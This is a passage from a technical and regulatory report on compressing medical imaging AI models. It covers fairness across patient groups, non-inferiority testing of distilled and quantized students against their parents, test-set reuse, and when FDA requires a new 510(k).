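They also designed a method for dividing a limited number of bits among the parts of a network according to how much patient groups rely on them. It estimates how much each group's loss depends on each part, then ranks the parts by their importance to the group that relies on them most. In the simpler version, the least important 20 percent of parts get 2 bits per weight, the next 40 percent get 4 and the rest get 8. The other version adjusts the number of bits during training, with a penalty on the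 gap in loss between the best-served and worst-served groups. The table gives percent accuracy for all patients, then for the worst-served group. The last column shows the version that learns its bits, which averaged 4.1 to 4.4 per weight.

| Data set and network | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit | FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick17k, DeiT-Tiny | 53.0 / 47.0 | 53.0 / 47.0 | 45.5 / 40.2 | 51.8 / 46.0 |
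| Fitzpatrick17k, TinyViT | 56.3 / 50.0 | 55.5 / 49.5 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 53.6 / 48.2 |
| Fitzpatrick17k, ResNet18 | 50.6 / 44.1 | 50.5 / 44.0 | 23.4 / 19.0 | 45.3 / 41.5 |
| ISIC 2019, DeiT-Tiny | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.3 / 81.0 | 81.4 / 79.1 | 81.1 / 79.3 |
| ISIC 2019, TinyViT | 84.8 / 82.9 | 84.6 / 82.5 | 53.3 / 47.6 | 82.7 / 81.1 |
| ISIC 2019, ResNet50 | 76.8 / 75.8 | 76.4 / 75.9 | 57.8 / 51.9 | 82.2 / 80.8 |

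Storing every weight in 8 bits never lowered accuracy for the worst-served group by more than half a percentage point. That is reassuring for a manufacturer who only wants to quantize, although Woergaard and Selvan rounded only the weights, not the signals between layers. Storing weights in 4 bits usually did so much damage that it would show in any average. The exception was DeiT-Tiny on ISIC 2019, where average accuracy rose by 0.1 points while accuracy for the worst-served group fell by 1.9. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened from 0.8 to 5.7 points, and about three of those extra points came from the best-served group improving.

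FairQuant's advantage over plain 4-bit storage is harder to interpret because Woergaard and Selvan retrained their own models for ten rounds but did not retrain the plain ones. On ISIC 2019, the FairQuant version of ResNet50 beat the full-precision original, which they attribute to the additional training. That training probably explains some of the benefit elsewhere too. In the one case where plain 4-bit storage lowered performance for the worst-served group while the average held steady, the learned version did hardly any better for that group.

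Moderate pruning also did little measurable harm in dermatology. In *FairPrune*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2022) compared their own method with an ordinary pruning method on the same two collections. With the ordinary method, removing 35 percent of the weights on Fitzpatrick17k lowered average sensitivity from 53.8 to 53.2 percent and slightly narrowed the gap between darker and lighter skin. Removing half the weights on ISIC 2019 lowered average sensitivity from 70.9 to 70.6 percent and slightly widened the gap between women and men. These results fit the review of earlier work in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026), which reports that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that disparities emerge when developers remove a large share of the weights.

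### Distillation can move a gap either way

The effects of distillation are less predictable. *What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) compared parents with students class by class on ImageNet, a benchmark of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories. One student scored 78.8 percent overall and its parent 81.0. After adjusting for that difference, the study found a statistically significant change in 397 categories. About 50 would pass the test by chance, so most of the changes are probably real, and they include both gains and losses. Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 5 cut the number to 206. In separate tests on data with group labels, including face photographs, higher temperatures also narrowed the gaps between groups, sometimes to less than the parent's, but temperatures of 20 and above did not have this benefit.

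Medical results are also mixed. Manisa and colleagues graded diabetic retinopathy and reported an F1 score for each grade, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are correct. The student that outscored their ResNet-50 parent on kappa had a lower F1 than the parent for mild disease (0.55 against 0.62) but a higher one for the most advanced grade (0.64 against 0.58). The best student of the Swin Transformer beat its parent on every grade of disease, including the rare severe grade. These are single runs, and the test set had only 30 mild and 17 severe cases. One more missed severe case would lower sensitivity for that grade by 6 percentage points, so the study cannot show whether distillation helps or harms patients with the rarest grades.

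How a compressed model is trained can determine which patients lose from compression. In *Masked Privileged-Information Distillation for Multimodal Skin Lesion Classification Under Missing Clinical Metadata* (2026), the parent and student both used clinical information along with the image, but the developers trained the student to work when that information was missing. With complete records, the student's balanced accuracy (its average sensitivity across the diagnoses) was 78.4 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for a parent nine times its size. With no clinical information, the student scored 70.6 percent and the parent 45.2 percent, so a hospital with patchy records would be much better off with the student.

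A student can also beat its parent on average without improving on rare conditions. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) reports a student that beat its parent by 4 percentage points on average, entirely because of diseases that were common in its training data. On the rarest quarter of diseases, which had a median of seven training cases, the parent was 1.6 points ahead, though the difference was not statistically significant. The student's average lead would shrink or reverse on a test set with more of the rare diseases.

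Outside medicine, a single student model can narrow one gap between groups and widen another. In *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026), a student trained on census records had a smaller gap in error rates than its parent between the sexes (0.080 against 0.093) but a larger one between racial groups (0.490 against 0.431). Some of those racial groups may have been very small, since the minimum size was 20 people. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) reports that distilling speech recognition models narrowed the gaps between accents but widened an ethnic gap for one pair of models. Removing half the weights from another model more than doubled the gap between Black and Asian speakers. The paper suggests that pruning tends to remove weights that serve uncommon inputs, while quantization treats all weights in a block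 alike.

### Compressing with limits on group losses

Several teams have tried to control these effects during compression, which requires a definition of fairness. *Integrating Fairness and Model Pruning Through Bi-level Optimization* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the gap between groups in the compressed model from the difference in how much each group lost to compression. Suppose the parent is 90 percent accurate for men and 80 percent for women. If compression lowers both by 5 points, the losses are equal and the 10-point gap remains. If it lowers accuracy for men to 82 percent and leaves women at 80, the gap shrinks to 2 points, although accuracy has not improved for either group.

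Wu and colleagues' FairPrune narrowed gaps between groups largely by lowering sensitivity in the better-served group. It removes weights that matter a lot to that group and little to the other. On Fitzpatrick17k, where the original model did better on darker skin, the gap in sensitivity narrowed from 8.6 to 4.2 percentage points, but sensitivity fell from 58.1 to 51.9 percent for darker skin and from 49.5 to 47.7 percent for lighter skin. On ISIC 2019, FairPrune nearly eliminated the gap between women and men, mostly by lowering women's sensitivity from 73.3 to 67.4 percent. In the FairQuant experiments, the 4-bit TinyViT had one of the smallest gaps on Fitzpatrick17k because it misclassified nearly everyone. A narrower gap is therefore weak evidence of a better device unless the manufacturer also reports each group's result.

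Distillation can narrow accuracy gaps between patient groups without reducing accuracy for any group. In *Fair Distillation*, Masroor, Hassan and colleagues (2024) trained a separate parent for each group, then a single student that learned from the parent matching each patient's group. They report higher accuracy within groups and smaller gaps between them than earlier methods, on data that included skin, eye and chest X-ray images. But the student was as large as each parent and shared most of its weights with them, so the results do not show that a much smaller student could do the same.

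Choosing among many compressed versions can also work. In *FairCompressAgent*, Guo and Shi (2026) compressed a skin-image model in 40 ways, all designed to take patient groups into account. A version qualified if it lost at most one percentage point of average precision (the average share of correct calls for each diagnosis) and did not widen the gap in sensitivity between lighter and darker skin. Only 10 versions qualified. None of the 16 that used pruning alone or quantization alone did, although two rounds of retraining may have been too few. The version they selected replaced two large layers with smaller approximations and cut storage by 60 percent. On test images, its average precision was slightly higher than the original's (53.6 percent against 52.8) and its sensitivity gap was slightly smaller. Quantizing it as well widened the gap on the tuning images beyond the limit, so a manufacturer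 who combines methods has to test the combination.

Dai and colleagues also tried reducing a model's gaps between groups before pruning it, but this did not reliably keep the gaps small. A manufacturer that validated a parent for each patient group and then compressed it would be doing something similar. The experiments used photographs of faces, so the size of the effect may not carry over to medicine. Still, the medical studies give no reason to assume that a parent's results for women, for darker skin or for a rare finding hold after compression, except perhaps with 8-bit storage. A manufacturer would need to test the compressed model on each of these, with enough cases to detect a loss that matters.

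## What a comparison with the parent can and cannot prove

A manufacturer with a finished student model has three ways to compare it with the parent, listed here from least to most expensive. The manufacturer can run both models on unlabeled images and count how often they agree, which is the parent-only check. It can score both against the reference standard on the test set the parent has already passed. Or it can score both on fresh, sequestered data, meaning newly labeled images that nobody on the development team has seen.

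### Agreement on unlabeled images

The best argument for the parent-only check is its scale. Large, high-quality test sets are often hard to acquire in medicine, as Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) note in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a paper with several FDA co-authors. Unlabeled films are plentiful, so the maker of the invented chest X-ray product could run both models on a million of them, from every type of scanner its customers own. No labeled test set would come close to that coverage. A faulty conversion, such as one that lost the parent's running averages, would probably show up within hours.

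The agreement rate limits how much the accuracy of the parent and student can differ. Let d be the share of images on which they disagree. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only the remaining images can make their accuracy differ, and the difference is at most d. The student's accuracy is lower by exactly d if the parent is right on every image where they disagree.

Sensitivity has a much looser limit because it counts only patients with the disease. Let π be the prevalence, the share of images that show the disease. Among N images there are d·N disagreements and π·N diseased cases. In the worst case, every disagreement is a diseased case that the parent flags and the student misses, and then

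largest fall in sensitivity = d·N / (π·N) = d/π

Suppose the manufacturer runs both models on 10,000 films, of which 500 show a collapsed lung. The parent finds 450 of the 500. The student agrees with the parent on 98 percent of films, so they disagree on 200. If all 200 are among the 450 that the parent found, the student finds only 250. Sensitivity then falls from 90 percent to 50 percent, while accuracy falls by 2 percentage points. Specificity can fall by much less, at most d/(1 − π), where d is the disagreement rate and π is the prevalence. That is about 2.1 points here, because 95 percent of the films show no collapsed lung.

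Statisticians who plan diagnostic studies use a related inequality, given in *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study*. The difference between two tests' sensitivities cannot exceed the share of diseased cases on which the tests disagree. In an archive where nobody knows which patients are diseased, the difference still cannot exceed the share of all cases on which the tests disagree, divided by prevalence.

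A 40-point fall in sensitivity is the worst case. If the disagreements were spread evenly over diseased and healthy films, only about 10 of the 200 would involve a collapsed lung, and sensitivity could fall by no more than 2 points. Real student models probably fall between these two cases, but there is reason to doubt that they are close to the milder one, because Holste and colleagues found that the films on which pruned and original networks differed most were much more likely than others to show the rarest findings. For a rare finding, even a very high agreement rate proves little. In the earlier example, where sensitivity for pneumomediastinum fell from 80 to 20 percent, the two models could have agreed on 99.88 percent of films.

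Some extra information tightens the limit considerably:

- The manufacturer can count which model raised the flag. If the parent alone flagged 110 of the 200 disputed films and the student alone flagged 90, the student has lost at most 110 cases, or 22 points of sensitivity.
- It can run both models on patients already known to have the disease, such as those who received a chest tube the same day. Prevalence in that group is 100 percent, so 98 percent agreement limits the loss to 2 points. But patients who need a chest tube tend to have large collapses, and the limit would not apply to small ones.
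- It can establish the truth for the disputed films alone. Suppose radiologists who don't know which model flagged which film find a collapsed lung in 30 that only the parent flagged and in 12 that only the student flagged. The student then finds 18 fewer cases. If about 500 patients in the archive have the condition, its sensitivity is 3.6 points lower.

Reviewing only the films on which the models disagree is probably the most efficient of the three options, since it takes 200 reviews instead of 10,000. It measures the difference between the models but not the sensitivity of either, because nobody reviews the films that both models missed.

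A manufacturer could also try to show that agreement is high enough to make the worst case tolerable. At 5 percent prevalence, limiting the possible loss of sensitivity to 5 points requires at least 99.75 percent agreement, or at most 25 disagreements in 10,000 films. An 8-bit copy of the parent might achieve that. A distilled student probably would not, judging by the students that Stanton and colleagues tested on photographs, although their task had 100 categories, which makes agreement much harder than on a yes-or-no question. The limit would hold only for images like the ones compared, so a comparison on an ordinary archive would not cover images with an attacker's trigger.

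### Errors that both models make

Even perfect agreement shows only that the student is as good as the parent. An exact copy of the parent in the example would miss the same 50 collapsed lungs, and its agreement rate would still be 100 percent if the parent missed 400.

The parent's own test results therefore have to cover the patients in question. Neo's pneumonia model, which was trained on children's X-rays, did much worse on a collection of mostly adult X-rays than on a collection of children's X-rays. A student that copied it closely would have passed a check that only compared it with the parent on both collections. Such a check also counts improvements against the student. If the parent missed 50 cases, a student that finds 20 of them loses as much agreement as a student that misses 20 cases the parent found.

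Errors that a student shares with its parent can also raise its score in a labeled test, if the parent influenced the labels. FDA's 2022 guidance on clinical performance lists the output of another device among the possible sources of a reference standard. If a manufacturer used the parent to label films, or let radiologists see the parent's marks while labeling them, some of the parent's mistakes would enter the reference standard. The test would then count a student as correct for repeating those mistakes and wrong for avoiding them. FDA does not discuss this situation, but the risk follows from training a student to imitate its parent.

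The choice of cases can have a similar effect. FDA lets manufacturers enrich a test set with extra diseased or difficult cases. But its guidance on 510(k) submissions for software that marks abnormalities, *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), says it would not be appropriate to choose cases by how the device performed on them. A test set made of images the parent handled well would make the parent, and probably its student, look better than it is.

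### Testing for non-inferiority

Before scoring both models against the reference standard, the manufacturer has to decide how much loss is acceptable. In a non-inferiority test, this limit is called the margin, and the student passes only if the data rule out a loss that large. A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small test rarely detects even a large difference.

In its 510(k) guidance, FDA says such studies may be appropriate in some situations. It recommends running the new and old devices on the same data where feasible, and expects a manufacturer that modifies its own product to be able to do this. It also recommends checking how much the two devices' marks overlap, since devices with similar sensitivity and false positive rates may mark different structures. Here, agreement with the parent usefully supplements scoring against the truth.

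Using the same films for both models makes the data paired. Suppose the test includes 190 films with a collapsed lung:

| | Student flags | Student misses |
|---|---|---|
| Parent flags | 164 | 7 |
| Parent misses | 5 | 14 |

The parent's sensitivity is 90.0 percent (171 of 190) and the student's is 88.9 percent (169 of 190). The difference depends only on the 12 films where the models disagree, called discordant pairs. The parent alone was correct on 7 of them and the student alone on 5, a difference of 2 films in 190, or 1.1 percentage points. Allowing for chance, the data are compatible with a true loss of up to about 4.6 points, so the student passes if the allowed loss is 5 points. If the discordant films had split 8 to 4, the upper limit would have been about 5.7 points and the student would have failed. The 14 films that both models missed do not affect the difference, so the manufacturer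 should also set a minimum for the student's own sensitivity.

The number of diseased cases needed is roughly

n ≈ (zα + zβ)² · ψ / δ²

Here ψ is the share of diseased cases on which the models disagree, and δ is the margin. If the manufacturer accepts a 2.5 percent chance of passing a student that is worse by the full margin, zα is 1.96. If it wants an equally good student to pass 80 percent of the time (80 percent power), zβ is 0.84. With 6 percent disagreement and a 5-point margin, n is 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.0025, or about 190.

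Two models with 90 percent sensitivity and independent errors would disagree on 18 percent of diseased cases, and the same test would need about 565 such cases. A student that usually gives the same answers as its parent still needs to be tested, but it disagrees with the parent less often, so the test can use fewer cases.

Published designs give similar numbers. In *Clinical Validation of Multiparametric Ultrasound for Detecting Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer*, van den Kroonenberg, Jager and colleagues (2024) planned to compare ultrasound read with AI against MRI for guiding prostate biopsies. With a 5-point margin, 2.5 percent error, 80 percent power and an expected discordance of 10 percent, their method gave 350 patients, while the rough formula gives 314. They planned to recruit 438 to allow for unusable images and other losses. These totals include men without cancer because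 the study was designed to compare how often each approach detected cancer among all the men examined.

The number of cases needed to test sensitivity depends largely on prevalence. *Evaluation of single-view contrast-enhanced mammography as novel reading strategy* needed 112 malignant cases for a 10-point margin. That meant 373 cases in all at the expected prevalence of 30 percent, and it would have meant 2,240 at 5 percent. The chest X-ray manufacturer would have to collect about 3,800 consecutive films to get 190 with a collapsed lung, and each film would need a reference standard. Enriching the set with diseased cases would reduce that number, but FDA warns that results from an enriched set may not carry over to ordinary patients.

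The figure of 190 is optimistic in one respect, because it is calculated for a student that is truly as sensitive as its parent, and compressed models often lose a little sensitivity. If the student's true sensitivity is 2 points lower, only 3 points of the margin remain, and the manufacturer needs about 520 diseased cases for the same chance of passing. Halving the margin has an even larger effect, quadrupling the number of cases needed.

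To have the same power in a subgroup that contains a tenth of the diseased cases, the manufacturer needs 190 diseased cases in the subgroup and therefore about 1,900 overall, or 38,000 consecutive films. FDA asks for enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance and its uncertainty, but says full statistical power is unnecessary unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup. In a test with 190 diseased cases, such a subgroup would have 19, and the uncertainty about its change in sensitivity would be roughly 11 points either way, so the test might well miss a 10-point drop in the student's sensitivity in that subgroup.

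The usual formulas are also too lenient in small samples. Shan, Amei and Young (2015), in *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity*, calculated how often the standard approximation would wrongly pass a test that was worse by the full margin on both sensitivity and specificity. The intended rate was 5 percent, but with 5-point margins the actual rate was 8.2 percent for 50 diseased and 50 healthy patients, and 12.9 percent for 20 of each. Shan and colleagues recommend an exact method, which works through every possible table of results.

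Their combined test multiplies the error rates for sensitivity and specificity, so each can be about 22 percent while the product is still 5 percent. A student that is worse only in sensitivity could therefore pass about one time in five. Requiring each measure to pass separately at a 2.5 percent error rate avoids this.

### The old test set or a fresh one

The parent's test set is already labeled, and scoring the student on it takes minutes. It may be nearly as good as a new set for comparing the two models if the engineers never saw the images or detailed results, made only one student, and fixed the student's threshold before the test.

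Developers usually make several students, varying the temperature, architecture and amount of pruning, and may be tempted to keep the one that scores best. Suppose a manufacturer tests 20 students on the same 190 diseased films, and each student has a true sensitivity of 87 percent. Chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. If their errors were independent, the best student would typically score between 91 and 92 percent, above the parent's 90. Students of one parent share many errors, so the real spread would be narrower, but the best score would still be too high. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* therefore advises anyone who has used a dataset to choose among models to evaluate the chosen one on an independent dataset.

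Even pass-or-fail results can leak enough information about a test set to get inferior models approved. Feng, Pennello and colleagues simulated a developer who tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases. The developer submitted 50 modifications of a model that was already the best possible, so every change made it worse, and learned only whether each one passed. With a 10 percent error rate for each test and no correction for repeated testing, the procedure approved at least one inferior modification 75 percent of the time. By the end, it indicated that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. An honest developer with a larger test set would do much less damage, but the results would still overstate performance.

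Distillation is more likely than ordinary retraining to let test cases into the training data. Engineers can distill on unlabeled films from hospital archives. If the parent's test cases came from the same hospitals, some may end up in the distillation set unnoticed, and the student would then be tested on films it was trained on.

The simplest remedy is to use each test set only once. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends this but acknowledges that scarce data make it difficult. Another remedy is to limit what the developer learns from each test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposed a "reusable holdout", which gave valid accuracy estimates on synthetic data even after repeated use. Feng, Pennello and colleagues object that existing methods that guarantee valid estimates under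 reuse need far more data, or far more added noise, than is practical in many medical applications.

Their own procedures report only pass or fail and divide the permitted chance of a wrong approval among all the tests. Each result can influence what the developer tries next, so 15 tests in a row could involve any of 32,767 different comparisons. Dividing the permitted chance equally among all of them makes it very hard for good changes to pass. Their procedures are less strict because they reuse the share assigned to a test that the model passes and allow for the similarity between successive versions. In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 attempts, equal division approved about 2 changes on average and their best procedure approved about 5.5, with the same limit on the chance of a wrong approval. The best procedure requires the developer to describe the planned updates in advance,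 which a manufacturer could do for a series of compressed models.

Besides the controls on access and reuse described earlier, FDA recommends logging every use of the test data, including results the manufacturer never reported. It also recommends retiring images from outdated equipment and reporting results separately for reused and never-used cases. If a student does clearly better on the reused cases than on the new ones, its developers have probably tuned it to the reused cases.

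Fresh data avoid most of these problems and, unlike the old set, can show whether either model works on today's patients and scanners. *Machine learning for medical imaging* describes drops in performance between data sources for chest X-rays, retinal images, brain scans and other kinds of image, and argues that test data must match the patients on whom doctors will use the model. The main objection to fresh data is their cost, but once they are labelled, scoring the parent as well as the student adds almost nothing to it. If both models have 80 percent sensitivity on the fresh data where the parent once had 90, the student passes the comparison but the product still has a problem.

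### Losses that add up over several versions

A manufacturer may compress a model more than once and compare each version only with the one before. Suppose it distills a parent with 90 percent sensitivity, prunes the student, and then quantizes the result, allowing a loss of up to 3 percentage points at each step. Sensitivity could fall to 87 percent, then 84, then 81. Every version would pass its comparison, but the final product's sensitivity would be 9 points lower than the parent's.

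That sequence is the worst case the rule allows. A version that is worse by the full 3 points would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. But a version that loses 2 points will usually pass if the test is large enough, and three such losses add up to 6 points.

Drug researchers call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in software updates, and they name training a less complex model as one way a well-meaning manufacturer might propose worse versions. Their margin was 5 points. Each new version was 2.5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating between the two. When the rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended up significantly below where they started.

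This happened even though the rule required each version to be better than the last on at least one measure. Most compressed models could not meet that requirement, because their advantage is speed or size, so a manufacturer would probably test only for non-inferiority, which leaves more room for decline.

Comparing every version with the original parent limits the total loss to one margin, but it allows later versions to lose improvements made along the way. If one version reached 93 percent sensitivity, its successor could drop to 87 and still be within 3 points of the parent. In a simulation where proposed versions alternately improved and declined, Feng, Emerson and Simon found that comparing only with the original performed worst, and that comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance. The policies that reliably prevented bio-creep required each new version to be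 acceptable against every version approved before it. FDA's guidance on planned changes recommends comparison with two of these, the original device and its last modified version.

FDA researchers have also worked with the University of California, San Francisco, on procedures that guarantee an updated model is non-inferior to the original. According to *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, the procedures continually recalibrate or revise an underlying model's predictions, and the team tested them on predicting the risk of chronic lung disease. A distilled student is a new network, so the guarantee would not cover the step from parent to student. At most, it could cover later adjustments to the student's scores, with the student treated as the original model.

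## When US rules treat a compressed model as a changed device

A good test can show how much a student differs from its parent, but not whether the manufacturer must make a new submission to FDA before selling the student. That depends partly on what the manufacturer already has permission to sell. The student may be the first version it submits, a replacement for a parent already on the market, or a model distilled from another company's product. The main document on changes to software is FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), nonbinding guidance that FDA still listed as final in June 2026.

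If the maker of the hypothetical chest X-ray product has never sold the parent, the student can't count as a change to an authorized device. A company that introduces a device for the first time must submit a 510(k), unless that type of device is exempt or needs a different route. The submission covers the student as the device, and the parent is only a development tool. The parent's test results may help explain why the engineers expected the student to work, but the company still needs test results for the student.

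Another company could make a student without seeing the parent's weights by licensing the cleared product, running it on 200,000 films and training a small network on the outputs. Even if the student agreed with the cleared product on nearly every film, it would be a new device rather than a modification of an existing one, because the company doesn't hold the original clearance. The company would need its own 510(k). It could name the cleared product as the predicate, but would still have to show that the student is substantially equivalent to it.

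A company that prunes or quantizes a licensed copy is in a slightly different position because it alters a finished device. It may be what FDA calls a remanufacturer, meaning anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications, or its intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017), the companion guidance for changes other than software, does not cover remanufacturers that lack their own 510(k) for the device. FDA exempts some companies that merely repackage another firm's device or sell it under their own label, but compressing the model goes well beyond that.

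### Replacing a parent that is already on sale

When a manufacturer wants to replace its own cleared parent model with a compressed version, federal regulation requires a new 510(k) if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". A possible significant effect is enough, and improvements count, so a student model that found many more collapsed lungs than its parent would also need a new 510(k). The regulation also requires one for a major change in intended use, which compression does not normally involve.

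The 2017 guidance does not name distillation, pruning or quantization, and its examples are mostly devices such as infusion pumps, laboratory analyzers and surgical robots. Applying it to compressed models therefore requires inference. But FDA has treated its main categories as relevant to AI. Zagoudis (2019) reported that an FDA discussion paper on AI software listed the same three kinds of change that may require a submission: changes to serious risks, to the controls on those risks, and to clinical performance.

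The manufacturer makes the initial decision about whether a change needs a new 510(k), using a flowchart in the guidance. If it does, the manufacturer may not sell the changed device until FDA clears it. Otherwise, it keeps a written record of its reasons and ships the new version.

Two early questions let some changes through quickly. The first is whether the manufacturer made the change solely to strengthen cybersecurity. Compressing a model so that scans never have to leave the hospital could improve security, but the change qualifies only if it has no other effect on the software, and a student model changes the outputs. The second is whether the change only restores the device to its last cleared specification. If FDA had cleared an 8-bit model and an update accidentally dropped its running averages, putting them back would probably qualify, but replacing the parent with a student would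 not.

The flowchart then turns to harm. A new 510(k) is likely necessary if three things are true:

- The change creates or modifies a hazard, a hazardous situation or a cause of one.
- The resulting harm could be serious, meaning an injury that needs professional medical treatment, or worse.
- The cleared device does not already control the risk effectively.

The manufacturer's risk file should already include a missed collapsed lung, which can be serious. But the student model adds a new cause of that risk, an error that the parent did not make. In a similar FDA example, the maker of a brain-activity monitor adds a new calculated measure to the display. The risk of misleading a physician already existed, but an error in the new calculation is a new cause that the cleared device does not control, so the maker needs a new 510(k).

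The X-ray manufacturer could reply that a radiologist still reads every film, and that this protects patients from the student's misses as well as the parent's. FDA accepts that existing controls can cover new causes. The strength of the reply depends on how the hospital uses the software. A radiologist who reads every film promptly may catch most of the student's misses, but one who starts with the flagged films may take hours to reach a collapsed lung that the software didn't flag.

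The manufacturer might also argue that the student changes the answer on very few films, but FDA leaves limited room for this argument. It regards software failures as systematic, so traditional statistics cannot give their probability. When nobody can estimate the overall probability of harm, it recommends judging risk by severity alone. This advice fits a programming bug better than a neural network, whose error rate can be measured. But measuring that rate requires films with a reference standard, and the student's rate of agreement with its parent would not be enough.

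A related question is whether the change requires a new or modified control against serious harm. In another example, the maker of a surgical robot increases the distance an instrument may travel after a fault before the robot stops it. The maker concludes from its own analysis that the wider limit is safe, but it still needs a new 510(k) because the limit was a risk control. If it improves the calculation and keeps the limit, it does not need a new 510(k) on this ground. Adding a warning about bedside films to make a student model safe enough would more closely resemble widening the limit.

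The last question in the flowchart is whether the change could significantly affect clinical functionality, or performance specifications directly associated with the intended use. This is probably the hardest question for a student model to get past. In FDA's closest example, a manufacturer modifies an algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms in intensive care. The change is meant to improve the algorithm and affects its sensitivity and specificity, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k).

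Two other examples concern speed, the usual reason for compressing a model. In the first, a software change makes a laboratory analyzer 20 percent faster by shortening the chemical reaction. This change needs a new 510(k) because a shorter reaction could affect the result. In the second, an analyzer becomes 5 percent faster by moving samples into position more quickly, which doesn't require a new 510(k). Compression is more like the first change because it saves time in the step that produces the diagnosis, while loading images faster would be like the second.

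### How the three compression methods fit FDA's categories

Besides the flowchart, the guidance describes several common software changes. The most relevant to compressed models is a change to a "core algorithm", meaning one that directly contributes to the device's intended use. A network that detects disease on X-rays is a core algorithm. FDA warns that a complete rewrite of a core algorithm may need a new 510(k) even "with the same performance claims and risk profile", because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly.

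A distilled student with a new architecture fits that description well, because the manufacturer makes the same claims for it as for the parent but keeps none of the parent's weights. Those weights serve the same function as the handwritten rules in an older detection program. A manufacturer could object that it has rewritten hardly any code, since the program that loads the image and runs the network may be unchanged and only the file of weights is new. But if "algorithm" meant only that code, the manufacturer could replace everything that recognizes a collapsed lung without changing the core algorithm.

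Pruning is harder to classify. Removing a few weights without retraining modifies the algorithm but hardly rewrites it, while repeated pruning and retraining is closer to a rewrite. The amount pruned also matters. Moderate pruning did little harm on average in the dermatology studies, but heavy pruning left Yan and colleagues' retinal network almost unable to detect severe disease. A manufacturer planning to remove 90 percent of the weights would find it hard to rule out a significant effect on performance.

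Quantization without retraining is the easiest kind of compression to justify as a minor change. It keeps the parent's architecture and changes each weight slightly, and much of the engineering consists of new libraries and new chip instructions. FDA would call new libraries an "infrastructure" change, and software changes to support a new hardware platform an "architecture" change. For both, it tells manufacturers to consider the extent of the change and its effect on the device. An 8-bit copy might therefore need only a documented analysis, if rounding the signals between layers does not harm performance on the new hardware. Storing weights in 4 bits is much riskier, as Woergaard and Selvan's skin-image experiments showed.

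Manufacturers often make several of these changes at once. The X-ray manufacturer might distill the parent, quantize the student, choose a new threshold and move the product to a workstation with no graphics processor. FDA recommends assessing each change separately and then all of them together. If only one change needs a new 510(k), the manufacturer can release the others immediately if they don't depend on it. For example, if the student needs a 510(k), the manufacturer could release a faster image viewer right away but would have to hold the student's threshold until the student is cleared.

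### The argument that compression is refactoring

The best argument against requiring a new submission is that compression is a form of refactoring, which FDA defines as restructuring a program internally without changing its clinical performance specification. FDA considers a minor change unlikely to need a new 510(k) if it makes the software easier to maintain and keeps it within its specification.

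Suppose the cleared specification requires at least 87 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity for pneumothorax, and the student model scores 89 and 91 percent on a good test. The intended use, display and brochure have not changed. The manufacturer could argue that users care no more about the weights than about how the code is organized. It could add that FDA acknowledges that, for many software design changes, following the quality rules can reasonably assure safety and effectiveness without a new 510(k).

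This argument is fairly persuasive for an 8-bit copy that gives nearly the same score as the parent on every film, but much weaker for a distilled student. Programmers who refactor ordinary software generally expect it to give the same outputs as before, and they can test for that. A student will give a different score on most films, and on some the difference will change the answer. It can also meet a specification for average performance while missing most cases of a rare finding that the specification does not cover. FDA's definition of refactoring refers only to the specification, which helps the manufacturer, but the same passage adds that a significant rewrite likely requires a new 510(k). The warning about core algorithms weakens the manufacturer's argument even more, because it concerns a rewrite whose performance claims have not changed.

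Reasonable people could still disagree about whether a particular student model needs a new clearance. FDA admits in the guidance that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret words like "significant" differently, and it encourages manufacturers to ask about gray areas. Asking first seems wise for a distilled student, because selling a device without a required new clearance is illegal even if the device works well.

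### Passing tests does not remove the duty to submit

Under the guidance, the manufacturer assesses risk before running the routine tests. If it concludes that it does not need a new 510(k), successful verification (checking that the software meets its specifications) and validation should confirm this. If a test gives an unexpected result, the manufacturer goes through the flowchart again. But if the assessment finds that the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, the manufacturer must submit a new 510(k) even if every test goes as planned.

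In the earlier example, the student model passed a comparison in which the manufacturer had chosen to accept a loss of up to 5 percentage points of sensitivity. If the manufacturer had already concluded that distillation could significantly affect sensitivity, it would still need to file the submission, and could include the passing result as evidence. FDA could then consider whether a 5-point loss was acceptable and whether the test included enough rare findings.

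The quality rules require the manufacturer to do the testing whether or not a change needs a submission, so a decision not to file does not justify relying on the parent's evidence. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that under the quality regulation now in force, design changes trigger verification after a product's release. Replacing the parent with a student is a design change by any ordinary reading.

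This order makes the assessment difficult, because the manufacturer has to judge what a change could do before it has the results. The obvious basis for that judgment is general evidence about the method. Neo's distilled pneumonia model detected fewer cases than its parent at the same threshold, and Lan and colleagues' student did much worse on one organ. Both results have limitations, but they make it hard to argue in advance that a new student could not perform significantly worse than its parent.

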